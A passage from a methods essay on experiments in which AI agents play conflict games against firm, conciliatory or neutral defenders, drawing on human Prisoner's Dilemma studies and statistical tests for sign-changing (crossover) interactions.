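*Causal Attribution of Choice Behavior in Three N-Person Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Van Lange, Liebrand and Kuhlman, 1990) separated fear from greed by removing one incentive at a time. Each of five players held 15 guilders and decided whether to put 7.50 into a common pool. In the greed-only game, contributors got their money back unless all the others had also contributed, so contributing was never a risk. But if everyone else contributed, a player earned 7.50 more by holding back. In the fear-only game, players lost their contribution if anyone else held back, but gained nothing by holding back when all the others contributed. A third game combined both incentives.

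These games usefully made fear and greed worth the same amount, 7.50 guilders each. In the table above, the expansionist prefers taking the prize by 4 points, but the security seeker prefers pre-empting by only 2. An opponent that responds weakly to all incentives could therefore pass the first check and fail the second. Raising the chance of a first strike to 0.5 makes both margins 4, and the expansionist still waits when there is no prize.

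A further check can run during the experiment. Keiffer and Deutsch had their subjects write down, before each choice, what they expected the other participant to do. They then computed an "exploitation ratio", the share of choices that were competitive when a subject expected cooperation, and a "defense ratio", the share that were competitive when a subject expected competition. An experimenter can likewise ask a language model, before it decides, to estimate the chance that the other side will strike first. If an opponent puts that chance near zero and attacks anyway, the attack was probably not defensive. The question can itself make an agent think about being attacked, so some runs should leave it out.

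Motives may change during play, though researchers usually treat them as fixed. Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013) ran experiments on how people's concern for another person's payoff changes with that person's intentions or past behaviour. A reward function stays the same however the defender acts, but a language model playing a written role could drift from it, so the checks are worth repeating after the opponent has met each posture.

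### What counts as firmness

A firm defender can resist attacks, threaten to strike first, or hold more force. These are separate properties, and calling all of them "firmness" makes a result hard to interpret. In the invented game, resistance is r and the threat is s. Force determines how much damage the defender does when it fights, so it affects both K (the loss from an attack that meets resistance) and L.

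Force should be equal in every cell. Suppose a conciliatory defender keeps r at 0.2 but has an army that raises K from 2 to 25. The expansionist now expects 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 25 = −1 from attacking, so it waits, even though the defender's policy has not changed. If firm defenders were always better armed than conciliatory ones, researchers could credit firmness with deterrence that came from strength.

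The experiment should vary both resistance and threat. The next table combines two levels of each and shows the better choice for each opponent, using the same payoffs as before.

| Defender | Security-seeking opponent | Expansionist opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Yields, makes no threat (conciliatory) | waits | attacks |
| Resists, makes no threat | waits | waits |
| Yields, threatens | attacks | attacks |
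| Resists and threatens (firm) | attacks | waits |

The expansionist responds only to resistance, and the security seeker responds only to threat. Varying only resistance, for example by giving the defender only a wall, would therefore miss spirals, and varying only threat would miss deterrence failures. The main experiment varies both together. A follow-up uses the two mixed defenders to show which component changed each opponent's behavior.

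Some evidence from humans supports the defender that resists without threatening. Keiffer and Deutsch describe a 1967 study by Deutsch and colleagues in which a partner could answer uncooperative behaviour with punishment, generosity or a non-punitive response. The non-punitive response drew the most cooperation. Deutsch attributed this to the partner neither returning hostility nor letting the other player gain from it. In the terms used here, the non-punitive partner combined a high r with a low s.

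Conciliation makes equal force harder to arrange, because a defender that gives up weapons as a concession changes the balance of strength. One solution is to let the conciliatory defender keep all its forces but require several rounds of visible preparation before they can attack. They can still defend at once. The opponent can see that a surprise attack is unlikely, and neither side has become weaker.

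Postures need a manipulation check as much as opponents do. In his thesis, O'Grady modelled a partner's strategy as working through the impression it makes. Someone who cooperates unconditionally comes across as a martyr and invites exploitation, whereas someone who cooperates conditionally comes across as cooperative but not as a martyr. Before the main experiment, the experimenter can show each posture to a separate set of opponents and ask them how likely the defender is to resist, how likely it is to strike first, and how strong it is. The first two estimates should rise from conciliation to firmness, and the third should stay about the same.

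Information about the defender should also be the same in every cell. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Pool and Grofman report an experiment in West Germany. They told some players that, according to a spy, the computer was following a fixed strategy that might depend on the players' moves. Against one of the two programs, players without the hint cooperated in 25% of rounds and players with it in 37%, although uncooperative play would have earned them more. If only firm defenders announced their policy, the measured effect of posture would include the effect of the announcement.

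### Postures that respond to the opponent

An *unconditional* posture keeps r and s constant whatever the opponent does, while a *conditional* posture changes with the opponent's behaviour. The best-known conditional strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

How tit-for-tat treats an opponent depends on what the opponent does, so it is neither a firm nor a conciliatory posture. It always cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates, and it defects in every round after the first against one that always defects. A defender playing tit-for-tat would therefore be conciliatory toward peaceful opponents and firm toward aggressive ones. Anyone who then sorted the runs by how harsh the defender had been would find that harshness correlated with conflict, even if it had caused none.

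The conclusion we draw from Keiffer and Deutsch's experiment depends on whether we call tit-for-tat firm or conciliatory. Their subjects believed that they were playing 30 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against another person, but a program made the other person's choices. In the standard two-person version, subjects made an average of 17.2 cooperative choices against a program that always cooperated, 21.7 against tit-for-tat and 8.0 against a program that always defected. We can therefore read the tit-for-tat result as firmness drawing more cooperation than unconditional kindness, or as conciliation drawing more than unconditional hostility.

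An opponent's harshness can vary separately from its conditionality, meaning whether its strategy depends on the player's moves. Hartman, in *The Motivational Basis of Sex Differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, used both accommodating and exploitative partners, some with conditional strategies and some with unconditional ones.

Even within tit-for-tat, the details matter more than one might expect. Pool and Grofman's computer copied the player's last move with probability p and did the opposite otherwise. The payoffs, in pfennigs, were 5 for each player if both cooperated and 0 for each if both defected. A lone defector won 8 and a lone cooperator lost 3. A player who always cooperates meets cooperation with probability p, and earns on average

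5p − 3(1 − p) = 8p − 3

A player who always defects meets cooperation only when the computer fails to copy, and earns

8(1 − p) = 8 − 8p

Constant cooperation is better if p is above 11/16, or about 0.69. The experiment used values on either side, 5/8 and 7/8. At 5/8, the player earns 2 pfennigs a round by cooperating and 3 by defecting. At 7/8, the player earns 4 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

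The 41 players, aged 15 to 21, were far from perfectly rational, but their behavior shifted in the predicted direction. They cooperated in 30% of rounds against the program that copied with probability 5/8 and 48% against the one that copied with probability 7/8. When the computer switched from 5/8 to 7/8 between the first two games, cooperation rose from 32% to 48%, and when it switched the other way, cooperation fell from 42% to 26%. Both programs looked roughly like tit-for-tat, so readers could not have predicted the result from a report that the defender "usually reciprocated".

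An analyst could also mistake the retaliation that follows an unintended error for a spiral caused by firmness. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that such errors lowered cooperation when a partner played strict tit-for-tat.

The main experiment should therefore use only unconditional postures. Tit-for-tat is worth testing as a policy, particularly because it resembles Jervis's recommendation to combine credible threats with credible reassurance. It can have its own column in a later experiment, with the exact probability of copying stated.

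### Assigning postures at random

When defenders choose their own postures and usually judge opponents well, firmness looks harmful, with conflict in 42% of firm encounters and 30% of conciliatory ones. Counts for 100 runs with each type of opponent show where the gap comes from:

| Opponent type | Firm runs | Attacks | Conciliatory runs | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionist | 80 | 32 | 20 | 14 |
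| Security-seeking | 20 | 10 | 80 | 16 |
| Both | 100 | 42 | 100 | 30 |

The firm defenders met 80 expansionists and 20 security seekers, so they faced more of the type that attacks more often. If the experimenter assigns each posture to half of the runs with each type, we should expect 45 attacks per 100 runs under either posture, and the false difference disappears.

The analyst could also remove this error by comparing postures separately within each type, since the experimenter knows the types. But a defender that chooses its own posture may also respond to other features of the run. Suppose a security-seeking opponent attacks in 45% of runs on a crowded map and 25% on a roomy one, whatever the posture, and the defender is firm in 80% of crowded runs and 20% of roomy ones. With equal numbers of both maps, the opponent attacks 41% of firm defenders and 29% of conciliatory ones, so firmness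 appears to cause a spiral even though it has no effect. Comparing postures within each map would fix this, but only if the analyst thought to do it. Random assignment balances all such features on average, including ones nobody noticed.

Because the agents are programs, the experimenter can improve on random assignment alone by saving a starting position and playing it once under each posture, each time with a fresh copy of the same opponent. The map, resources and first move are then identical across postures. Chance still affects what follows, so measuring the conflict rates takes many starting positions.

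The fresh copy is important because it has no memory of earlier defenders, which would otherwise affect how the opponent treats later ones. Keiffer and Deutsch had this problem with human subjects. They planned for each subject to play 120 rounds, 30 with each of three programs and 30 with another person. They varied the order and told subjects that they would play each series with a new person, but earlier partners still affected how subjects treated later ones. Keiffer and Deutsch had to limit the analysis to the first 30 rounds, which left six subjects for each combination of game and program.

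### The neutral posture and the opponent without a type

The neutral posture turns the 2 by 2 design into a 2 by 3. It splits each posture effect into the change that firmness causes and the change that conciliation causes:

| Opponent type | Conciliatory | Neutral | Firm | Firm minus neutral | Neutral minus conciliatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
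| Expansionist | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The last two columns add up to the posture effect. In the invented figures, firmness and conciliation contribute equally for each type. If the neutral rate for the security seeker were 0.20 instead, firmness would account for the whole difference, and a policymaker could prevent as many attacks by avoiding threats as by reassuring the opponent. If it were 0.50, conciliation would account for the whole difference, and avoiding threats without offering reassurance would not help.

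The experiment needs a neutral posture, but one is hard to define. One option is to hide the posture, so that the opponent has to rely on what it knows about defenders in general. In the invented population, half of the defenders are firm and 16 in 100 strike first, so an opponent that can't see the posture should put r at 0.5 and s at 0.16. The security seeker then expects −1 from attacking and −1.6 from waiting, so it attacks. By this baseline, firmness did not provoke the security seeker, because it would have attacked anyway, and only conciliation changed its behavior.

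An equally reasonable definition of the neutral posture is a visible defender that resists half of all attacks and strikes first with probability 0.05. The security seeker now expects −1 from attacking and −0.5 from waiting, so it waits. Against this baseline, firmness did provoke the attack and conciliation made no difference. The opponent, the payoffs and the other two postures are the same under both definitions. With r at 0.5, the conclusion changes when s passes 0.1, so an experimenter who chose the neutral posture after seeing the data could get either one. The definition therefore has to be written down before the first run. If the budget is large enough, including both baselines would be informative, because the difference between them measures how much uncertainty alone frightens the opponent.

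Free play, in which the defender decides for itself, makes a poor baseline. The defender has no fixed posture, so free play cannot serve as the middle column. Keiffer and Deutsch included 30 rounds in which subjects played each other, to see how people behaved with a real partner, but left those rounds out of the main analysis because the two players' choices depended on each other.

The rows need a baseline as well, which is an opponent with no assigned type. For a language model, this means giving it the rules of the game without saying what the outcomes are worth to it. For a learner, it means keeping whatever reward the environment had before the experimenter changed it. (A scripted opponent has no equivalent, since it does nothing until someone writes a rule.)

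The unassigned opponent is a check on whether assigning a type changed behavior. If a language model attacks as often in the security-seeking role as it does without a role, the role may have had no effect, and the model may be cautious by default. The unassigned opponent is also the closest of the three to an agent whose aims nobody has set for a test. Its three conflict rates show whether firmness or conciliation leads to less conflict with it, but they cannot confirm the spiral model or the deterrence model, because its aims are unknown. The hypothesis test therefore uses only the six cells with known types, and the three unassigned cells go into a separate comparison.

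### Human players with different motives

The programmed-partner experiments of the 1960s varied the partner's posture but usually didn't measure the subject's type. Keiffer and Deutsch summarise one by Solomon (1960), in which a stooge always cooperated, always competed or matched the subject's behaviour. Subjects cooperated most with the matching stooge and viewed it most favourably, and they didn't cooperate much with either of the others. Keiffer and Deutsch also cite several experiments in which individualistic or competitive players exploited partners that cooperated unconditionally, as the deterrence model would predict for conciliation.

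Keiffer and Deutsch's results suggest that a single average can hide large differences between subjects. In the standard game, subjects facing the program that always cooperated made anywhere from 1 to 30 cooperative choices out of 30. Keiffer and Deutsch explain this spread by arguing that the program rewards whatever a subject happens to do first. Differences in motive would produce the same spread. They instructed all subjects to adopt the same motive but did not measure whether the instruction worked, so their data cannot separate the two explanations.

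They also found that the way they presented the payoffs could matter more than the partner's strategy. In one version, cooperating gave the other player 10 cents and the chooser nothing, while competing gave the chooser 10 cents and took 20 from the other player. In another, cooperating gave the chooser 10 cents, while competing gave the chooser 20 and took 30 from the other player. For any pair of choices, each player ended up with the same amount in both versions. Yet against the program that always cooperated, subjects made 5.7 cooperative choices on average in the first version and 26.2 in the second. With six people per cell these averages are rough, but the gap is a good reason to describe the payoffs the same way in every cell of an AI experiment.

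Kuhlman and Marshello (1975) came closest to the full design by crossing players' motives with their partners' strategies. They sorted players into prosocial, individualistic and competitive types, as Van Lange and Visser later did, and paired them in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a program that always cooperated, one that played tit-for-tat or one that always defected. That makes nine cells. Van Lange and Visser's summary of the study gives the pattern without the cell averages:

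| Player's motive | Always cooperates | Tit-for-tat | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | cooperation | cooperation | no cooperation |
| Individualistic | much less cooperation than with tit-for-tat | high cooperation | no cooperation |
| Competitive | no cooperation | no cooperation | no cooperation |

The prosocial players are a rough stand-in for security seekers, and the individualistic ones for expansionists. Prosocial players cooperated with a kind partner and stopped when the partner was hostile, as the spiral model predicts. Individualistic players took advantage of unconditional kindness but cooperated with a partner that retaliated, as the deterrence model predicts.

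However, the study does not show a crossover, because only one of the two opposite effects appears whichever strategy we count as firm. Unconditional hostility, the nearest equivalent to firmness, did not make individualistic players cooperate either. If we count tit-for-tat as firm instead, it made individualistic players behave better but did not make prosocial players behave worse. Competitive players behaved the same with every partner, like the "bad" player in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, so they could not have shown a posture effect in either direction.

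Van Lange and Visser repeated the crossing in 1999 with 135 people and published the averages. Their one change was to have players and partners take turns choosing between five versions of the game, which differed in how much each side's payoff depended on the other. The table converts their results into uncooperative choices out of four, so a higher number means more conflict, as it does in the invented rates.

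| Player's motive | Always cooperates | Tit-for-tat | Always defects | Hostile minus kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 1.20 | 1.22 | 3.13 | +1.93 |
| Individualistic | 1.14 | 1.46 | 2.97 | +1.83 |
| Competitive | 1.70 | 2.32 | 3.36 | +1.66 |

Hostility made all three groups less cooperative, as the positive values in the last column show. The interaction between motive and the partner's strategy was statistically significant (p < 0.005), but the groups differed only in the size of this effect, so the interaction does not support both models.

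Unlike those in 1975, individualistic players cooperated slightly more with the unconditionally kind partner than with tit-for-tat. Van Lange and Visser suggest that this partner's power to choose the next version of the game gave them a reason to stay on good terms. If so, the same posture had a different effect because the partner had gained power, which is another reason to keep power equal across cells.

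Because of the payoffs, neither study could easily have found a reversal. In the middle one of Van Lange and Visser's five versions, defecting earned a player 32 points more than cooperating, whatever the partner did. Cooperating also can't change the behavior of a partner that defects in every round, so a player in that version who wants only points has no reason to cooperate with such a partner.

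## Measuring conflict and testing for a change of sign

Van Lange and Visser found a statistically significant interaction between players' motives and their partners' strategies, yet hostility made all three groups of players less cooperative. A test of the spiral and deterrence models has to distinguish that pattern from one in which the effect of hostility changes sign. The result also depends on how the experimenter measures conflict.

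### Which attacks to count

In the invented game, a firm defender strikes first in 30% of the runs in which the opponent waits, and a conciliatory one in 2%. The conflict rate leaves those strikes out. If the analyst counted all fighting instead, the figures would be:

| Opponent type | Any fighting, conciliatory defender | Any fighting, firm defender | Difference | Posture effect in the conflict rate |
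|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | 0.22 | 0.65 | +0.43 | +0.30 |
| Expansionist | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.13 | −0.30 |

Counting the defender's own attacks as conflict makes the spiral effect look larger than it is and hides more than half of the deterrence effect. Even an opponent that ignored posture and attacked in 40% of all runs would seem to react badly to firmness, because fighting would occur in 41% of runs against a conciliatory defender and 58% against a firm one.

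Games with many rounds have the opposite problem, because a defender that strikes first ends the run before the opponent has used all its chances to attack. Suppose an opponent attacks with probability 5% in each of ten rounds, whatever the defender's posture. It attacks 40% of defenders that never strike first. If the defender strikes with probability 5% at the end of each round, the opponent attacks first in only 33% of runs, so firmness appears to deter it. The analyst can correct this by dividing attacks by rounds played, which gives 5% in both cases.

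### Yes or no, how soon, how severe

A yes-or-no outcome ignores timing, so it can hide the effect of a posture that delays an attack without preventing it. The measured gap between postures also depends on the length of the run. If the opponent attacks with probability 5% per round under one posture and 10% under the other, the conflict rates after ten rounds are 40% and 65%. After forty rounds they are 87% and 98.5%, so the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to about 11. The experimenter should therefore fix the number of rounds before seeing any results.

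Time to first attack keeps this information but is harder to analyse. Researchers often compare times with a hazard ratio, which divides the rate of attacks per unit of time under one posture by the rate under the other. *Model-Free Tests for Hypotheses of No Quantitative and No Qualitative Interactions* (Koti, 2012) objects to using the standard sign-change test with hazard ratios. The test treats each standard error as a known constant, but the standard error of a hazard ratio depends on the effect being estimated. Koti compares median times instead and finds their standard errors by resampling the data. That works only if at least half the runs in each cell end in an attack. In the running example, the security-seeking opponent attacks only 20% of conciliatory defenders and the expansionist only 40% of firm ones, so two of the four medians don't exist.

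The numbers on a severity scale are partly arbitrary. Suppose peace scores 0, a threat 1, a raid 2 and an invasion 3. Under conciliation, 10% of runs end in invasion and the rest in peace, for an average of 0.3. Under firmness, 40% end in a threat and the rest in peace, for an average of 0.4, so firmness looks worse. If an invasion scores 10 instead, the outcomes keep the same order, but the averages become 1.0 and 0.4, and firmness looks better. Reporting the share of runs that reach each level is safer. In this example, firmness raises the share with at least a threat from 10% to 40% and lowers the share with an invasion from 10% to zero.

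The yes-or-no outcome is best for the main test because it needs no severity scale and exists in every cell. Time and severity can go into secondary analyses.

### The contrast and its standard error

At 50 runs per cell, the invented rates become counts of attacks. If a cell has n runs, and the conflict rates under firmness and conciliation are p and q, the standard error of the posture effect is

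√[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

The standardised effect is the posture effect divided by its standard error.

| Opponent type | Attacks on conciliatory defenders | Attacks on firm defenders | Posture effect | Standard error | Standardised effect | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 | +0.30 | 0.091 | 3.31 | 11.0 |
| Expansionist | 35 of 50 | 20 of 50 | −0.30 | 0.095 | −3.16 | 10.0 |

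The interaction contrast of 0.60 has a standard error of √(0.091² + 0.095²) = 0.131, so it is about 4.6 standard errors from zero. The usual two-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.96.

### Why a significant interaction is not enough

The same test can be significant when firmness works on one opponent and does nothing to the other. Suppose the security-seeking opponent attacks in 0.20 of runs under both postures, and firmness lowers the expansionist's rate from 0.70 to 0.30. The contrast is 0.40, or 3.3 standard errors at 50 runs per cell. But firmness raises neither opponent's attack rate, so there are no spiral failures and a defender could safely be firm with both.

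This happened in a clinical trial of cooling patients during brain surgery. Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles report in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* that 69% of cooled men had a good outcome, compared with 57% of men kept at normal temperature. Among women, the figures were 64% with cooling and 66% without. The interaction between sex and treatment was significant (p = 0.03), and the observed effects had opposite signs. But the 2-point difference among women could easily have been due to chance, so the trial gave little reason to think that cooling harmed them.

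The trial also could not have shown that cooling had no effect on women. Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, argue that testing for an effect in one group and none in the other is intractable, because no finite sample can show that an effect is exactly zero. They propose testing instead whether one effect is many times larger than the other. In the hypothetical case above, the 95% confidence interval for the security-seeking opponent's posture effect runs from about −0.16 to +0.16, which is consistent with a sizeable spiral.

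A common shortcut is to test each type separately and conclude that they differ if only one effect is significant. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011) reviewed 513 neuroscience articles for *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* and found 79 that compared effects this way, against 78 that tested the difference correctly. The shortcut fails with the following invented counts:

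| Opponent type | Attacks on conciliatory defenders | Attacks on firm defenders | Posture effect | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 | +0.20 | 0.03 |
| Expansionist | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | +0.14 | 0.16 |

The effects of firmness on the two opponent types differ by 0.06, with a standard error of 0.13 and a p-value of 0.65, so the data don't show that firmness provokes only security seekers. Even p-values that look far apart can be compatible with equal effects. The blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that results with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005 are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. If the results come from two identical experiments, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, so they differ by about 1.1 standard errors of the difference.

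A large p-value for the difference doesn't show that posture affects both types alike. Showing that requires a test whose null hypothesis is a difference at least as large as a chosen margin. *Testing for subgroup treatment effect consistency in the Cox model* (2026) develops such tests for time-to-event data and warns that comparing each group with the overall effect is a weaker check than comparing the groups with each other. In the running example, both posture effects are within 0.30 of the average, so with a margin of 0.40 they would count as consistent with it despite having opposite signs.

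### The Gail and Simon test

In 1985, the biostatisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for treatments that help some groups of patients and harm others. Its null hypothesis is that no two groups have effects of opposite sign. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics program, gives the formulas, which amount to three steps:

1. Divide each group's effect by its standard error and square the result.
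2. Add up the squares for the groups with positive effects, and separately for those with negative effects.
3. Take the smaller sum and reject the null hypothesis if it exceeds a critical value.

With two opponents, the sums in the running example are 11.0 and 10.0. The smaller, 10.0, is well above the critical value of 2.71 for two groups at the 5% level. In the example where firmness raised both attack rates, the negative sum is zero, so the test could not have detected a crossover however large the interaction was.

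A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5%, and the critical value is the square of that number. Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024) explain in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters* why this is enough even though the test involves two effects. A false crossover is most likely when one true effect is zero and the other is so large that its estimate almost certainly has the right sign. The test then goes wrong only if the estimate of the zero effect is more than 1.645 standard errors from zero in the direction opposite to the large effect, which happens 5% of the time. A standard correction for two tests would require 1.96 for each effect, which would reduce the test's power for no benefit.

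Hudson and Shojaie show that, for two groups, the p-value is half the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds the smaller sum. When the smaller sum is 10.0, the p-value is about 0.0008. The test is very cautious if posture affects neither opponent, because both estimated effects would then have to exceed 1.645 standard errors by chance and in opposite directions, which has a probability of 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005.

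With two opponents, testing for an ordinary interaction first, as some authors recommend, usually adds nothing. If both standardised effects exceed 1.645 in opposite directions and the standard errors are equal, the interaction contrast is at least 1.645 × √2 = 2.33 standard errors from zero, so it is significant anyway.

The test does not check which opponent has the positive effect and which has the negative one. If firmness calmed security seekers and provoked expansionists, the smaller sum could be just as large, although both models would be wrong. The analyst should therefore also require the effects to be in the predicted directions, with a standardised effect above 1.645 for the security-seeking opponent and below −1.645 for the expansionist.

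A significant crossover can also have effects too small to matter. To rule this out, the analyst can subtract a minimum from the size of each effect before dividing by its standard error. With a minimum of 10 percentage points, the standardised effects in the running example shrink to 2.2 and −2.1, which still pass.

If the experimenter plays each saved starting position under both postures, the standard error should be calculated from the differences within pairs, because the formula above assumes independent runs. Using the same positions for both opponent types can also correlate their two estimated effects. According to Miller and colleagues, the threshold of 1.645 still holds unless the correlation is below about −0.75.

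### More than two opponents, and a Bayesian alternative

*A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions* (Piantadosi and Gail, 1993) introduced a range test that uses only the largest and smallest standardised effects. It indicates a crossover if the largest is above a critical value and the smallest is below the negative of that value. With two opponents, the range test is equivalent to the Gail and Simon test. With more, the range test is better at detecting a crossover when the effect reverses for a few opponents, while the Gail and Simon test is better when it reverses for several.

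Both tests can miss a change of sign when the effects are mostly in one direction. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, simulated five-group trials in which a treatment's average effect was clearly positive but its sign differed between groups. In one scenario the ordinary interaction test was significant in 77% of simulations, the range test in 8% and the Gail and Simon test in 4%. An experiment with all four opponent types could have the same problem, because these tests detect a crossover only when the effects in the weaker direction are also clear.

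The choice of outcome and test can also decide the result. In one of Gail and Simon's examples, a trial with four groups of patients, the effect on the share of patients free of disease after three years was positive in one group and negative in the other three. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) gives a p-value of 0.088 for the Gail and Simon test on these data. If we apply it instead to the log hazard ratios that Boos and colleagues list for the trial, the p-value falls to about 0.03, although Koti's objection applies to that figure.

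*Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) describes another approach, which tests separately whether all effects could be positive or zero and whether all could be negative or zero, then reports the larger p-value. A test of this kind gives a p-value of 0.040 for the three-year shares. None of these overall tests identifies which groups have which sign, so *Simultaneous directional inference* adds follow-up tests that do, without raising the overall error rate.

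A Bayesian analysis instead calculates the probability of a sign change given the data and a prior, the analyst's starting assumptions. Bayman and colleagues' prior assumed that groups were probably similar and gave a 0.16 chance that cooling had opposite effects on men and women. The trial data raised that probability to 0.64, multiplying the odds by about nine. The Gail and Simon p-value for the same data was above 0.2. But when Bayman and colleagues counted only effects large enough to matter, roughly 10 percentage points in each direction, the probability of a sign change fell from 0.08 before the trial to practically zero after it.

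In the running example, we could start with a prior that makes every conflict rate between 0 and 1 equally likely in each cell. The probability of the predicted crossover is then 0.25 before the experiment and about 0.998 after 50 runs per cell. The Bayesian and standard answers agree here because both effects are large, but the prior would matter more with weaker data. We would need more evidence with a prior like Bayman and colleagues', which is based on the assumption that the two opponents respond alike, because the spiral and deterrence models predict that they respond in opposite directions.

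### What survives a change of scale

An interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) illustrate this with a driver covering 100 kilometres. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 saves only 14.

Loftus (1978) pointed out in *On interpretation of interactions* that equal changes in the probability of a correct answer need not reflect equal changes in what psychologists want to measure, such as how much people remember. In the experiment with AI agents, the corresponding hidden quantity is how strongly the opponent is inclined to attack.

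If firmness raises one opponent's conflict rate from 0.50 to 0.75 and another's from 0.10 to 0.25, the posture effects are 0.25 and 0.15, so there is an interaction. But the odds, the chance of attack divided by the chance of no attack, have tripled in both cases. In log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), both effects are 1.10 and the interaction disappears. Both scales are valid. A policymaker who wants to prevent attacks cares about rates, but someone asking whether firmness frightens one opponent more than another has no obvious reason to prefer rates to log-odds.

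A change of sign does not have this ambiguity, because 0.50 stays larger than 0.20 on any scale that preserves order. The next table shows the running example on four such scales.

| Scale | Effect for security-seeking opponent | Effect for expansionist opponent | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict rate | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Log-odds | +1.39 | −1.25 | +0.07 |
| Logarithm of the rate | +0.92 | −0.56 | +0.18 |
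| Square of the rate | +0.21 | −0.33 | −0.06 |

Both posture effects keep their signs when the scale changes, but the average effect does not, so the zero in the first row depends on the choice of scale. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, argue that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design (two main effects and an interaction) is always uninterpretable. Here the smallest is the average effect of posture.

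The evidence is also slightly weaker on the log-odds scale, where the smaller Gail and Simon sum is 8.8 instead of 10.0, still well above 2.71.

Psychologists also use "crossover" for a pattern that doesn't support the two models. Suppose firmness raises the security-seeking opponent's attack rate from 0.20 to 0.60 and the expansionist's from 0.50 to 0.55. The lines cross on a graph because the expansionist attacks more often than the security-seeking opponent under conciliation but less often under firmness. No order-preserving scale can remove this interaction, yet firmness provokes both opponents. The two models together predict a change of sign in the effect of posture, not in the difference between types.

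Interactions that survive rescaling may be uncommon. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant two-by-two interactions from one year of a psychology journal and classified only 4 as impossible to remove by rescaling. For 31 of the 66, the articles did not report enough tests for a strict classification, which is a good reason to publish the conflict rate and number of runs for every cell.

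### Floors and ceilings

A conflict rate cannot go below 0 or above 1, so posture can do little to change a rate that is already close to either limit. In the running example, firmness multiplies the security-seeking opponent's odds of attacking by 4 and divides the expansionist's by 3.5. The table applies the same factors to more extreme starting rates.

| Opponent type | Conciliatory | Firm | Posture effect |
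|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking, in a game where it rarely attacks | 0.01 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Expansionist, in a game where it nearly always attacks | 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.02 |

Both opponents are as sensitive to posture as before, but with 50 runs per cell, the expected difference between postures is only one or two attacks for each opponent. The analyst would probably conclude that posture made no difference.

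A ceiling can also create an interaction. Suppose firmness multiplies both opponents' odds by 4. The security seeker's rate rises from 0.20 to 0.50 and the expansionist's from 0.90 to 0.97, so the posture effects are +0.30 and +0.07. With 50 runs per cell, the contrast of 0.23 is 2.2 standard errors from zero, which is significant even though firmness raised both opponents' odds by the same factor. A ceiling cannot produce a change of sign, because it can shrink an effect to zero but not reverse it.

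Loftus's argument doesn't cover probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. The standard error formula also fails at these values, because it gives zero for a cell in which the opponent always or never attacks. The experimenter can use a small pilot to find payoffs that keep all the rates away from 0 and 1, then fix those payoffs before the main experiment.

### Four comparisons with the neutral posture

The crossover test compares only firmness with conciliation. The full prediction also covers the neutral posture, which gives four comparisons, each with a predicted sign. The standardised effects are again for 50 runs per cell.

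| Opponent type | Comparison | Predicted sign | Invented effect | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | Firm minus neutral | positive | +0.15 | 1.53 |
| Security-seeking | Neutral minus conciliatory | positive | +0.15 | 1.70 |
| Expansionist | Firm minus neutral | negative | −0.15 | −1.52 |
| Expansionist | Neutral minus conciliatory | negative | −0.15 | −1.57 |

The analyst can test each comparison against 1.645 in the predicted direction without correcting for the number of tests, because all four must pass. If the full prediction is false, at least one comparison has a true effect of zero or the wrong sign, and that comparison passes by chance at most 5% of the time.

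At 50 runs per cell, only one of the four comparisons passes, even though the crossover test on the same data is highly significant. This is because each comparison covers only half of a posture effect, while its standard error is about as large as before. The data would support a change of sign but would not show whether threats, reassurance or both caused it.

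## How many runs the experiment needs

In the running example, 50 runs per cell were enough to show a change of sign but not enough to show whether threats or reassurance caused it. The number of runs needed therefore depends on what the experimenter wants to show. It also depends on the target for *power*, the probability that a test detects an effect that exists, which is usually 80%.

An interaction is much easier to detect when the effect fully reverses between groups than when it is only weaker in one of them. Statisticians often warn that interactions need very large samples, but they mostly have the second case in mind.

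### Where the warnings come from

In the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman compares a treatment's main effect with an interaction, the difference between the treatment's effects on two groups such as men and women. The interaction is a difference between two differences, each estimated from half the people, so its standard error is twice that of the main effect. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect, which makes its ratio to its standard error a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction takes 4² = 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect.

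A study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for such an interaction. Studies that detect it overestimate its size more than threefold on average, because only an unusually large estimate reaches significance.

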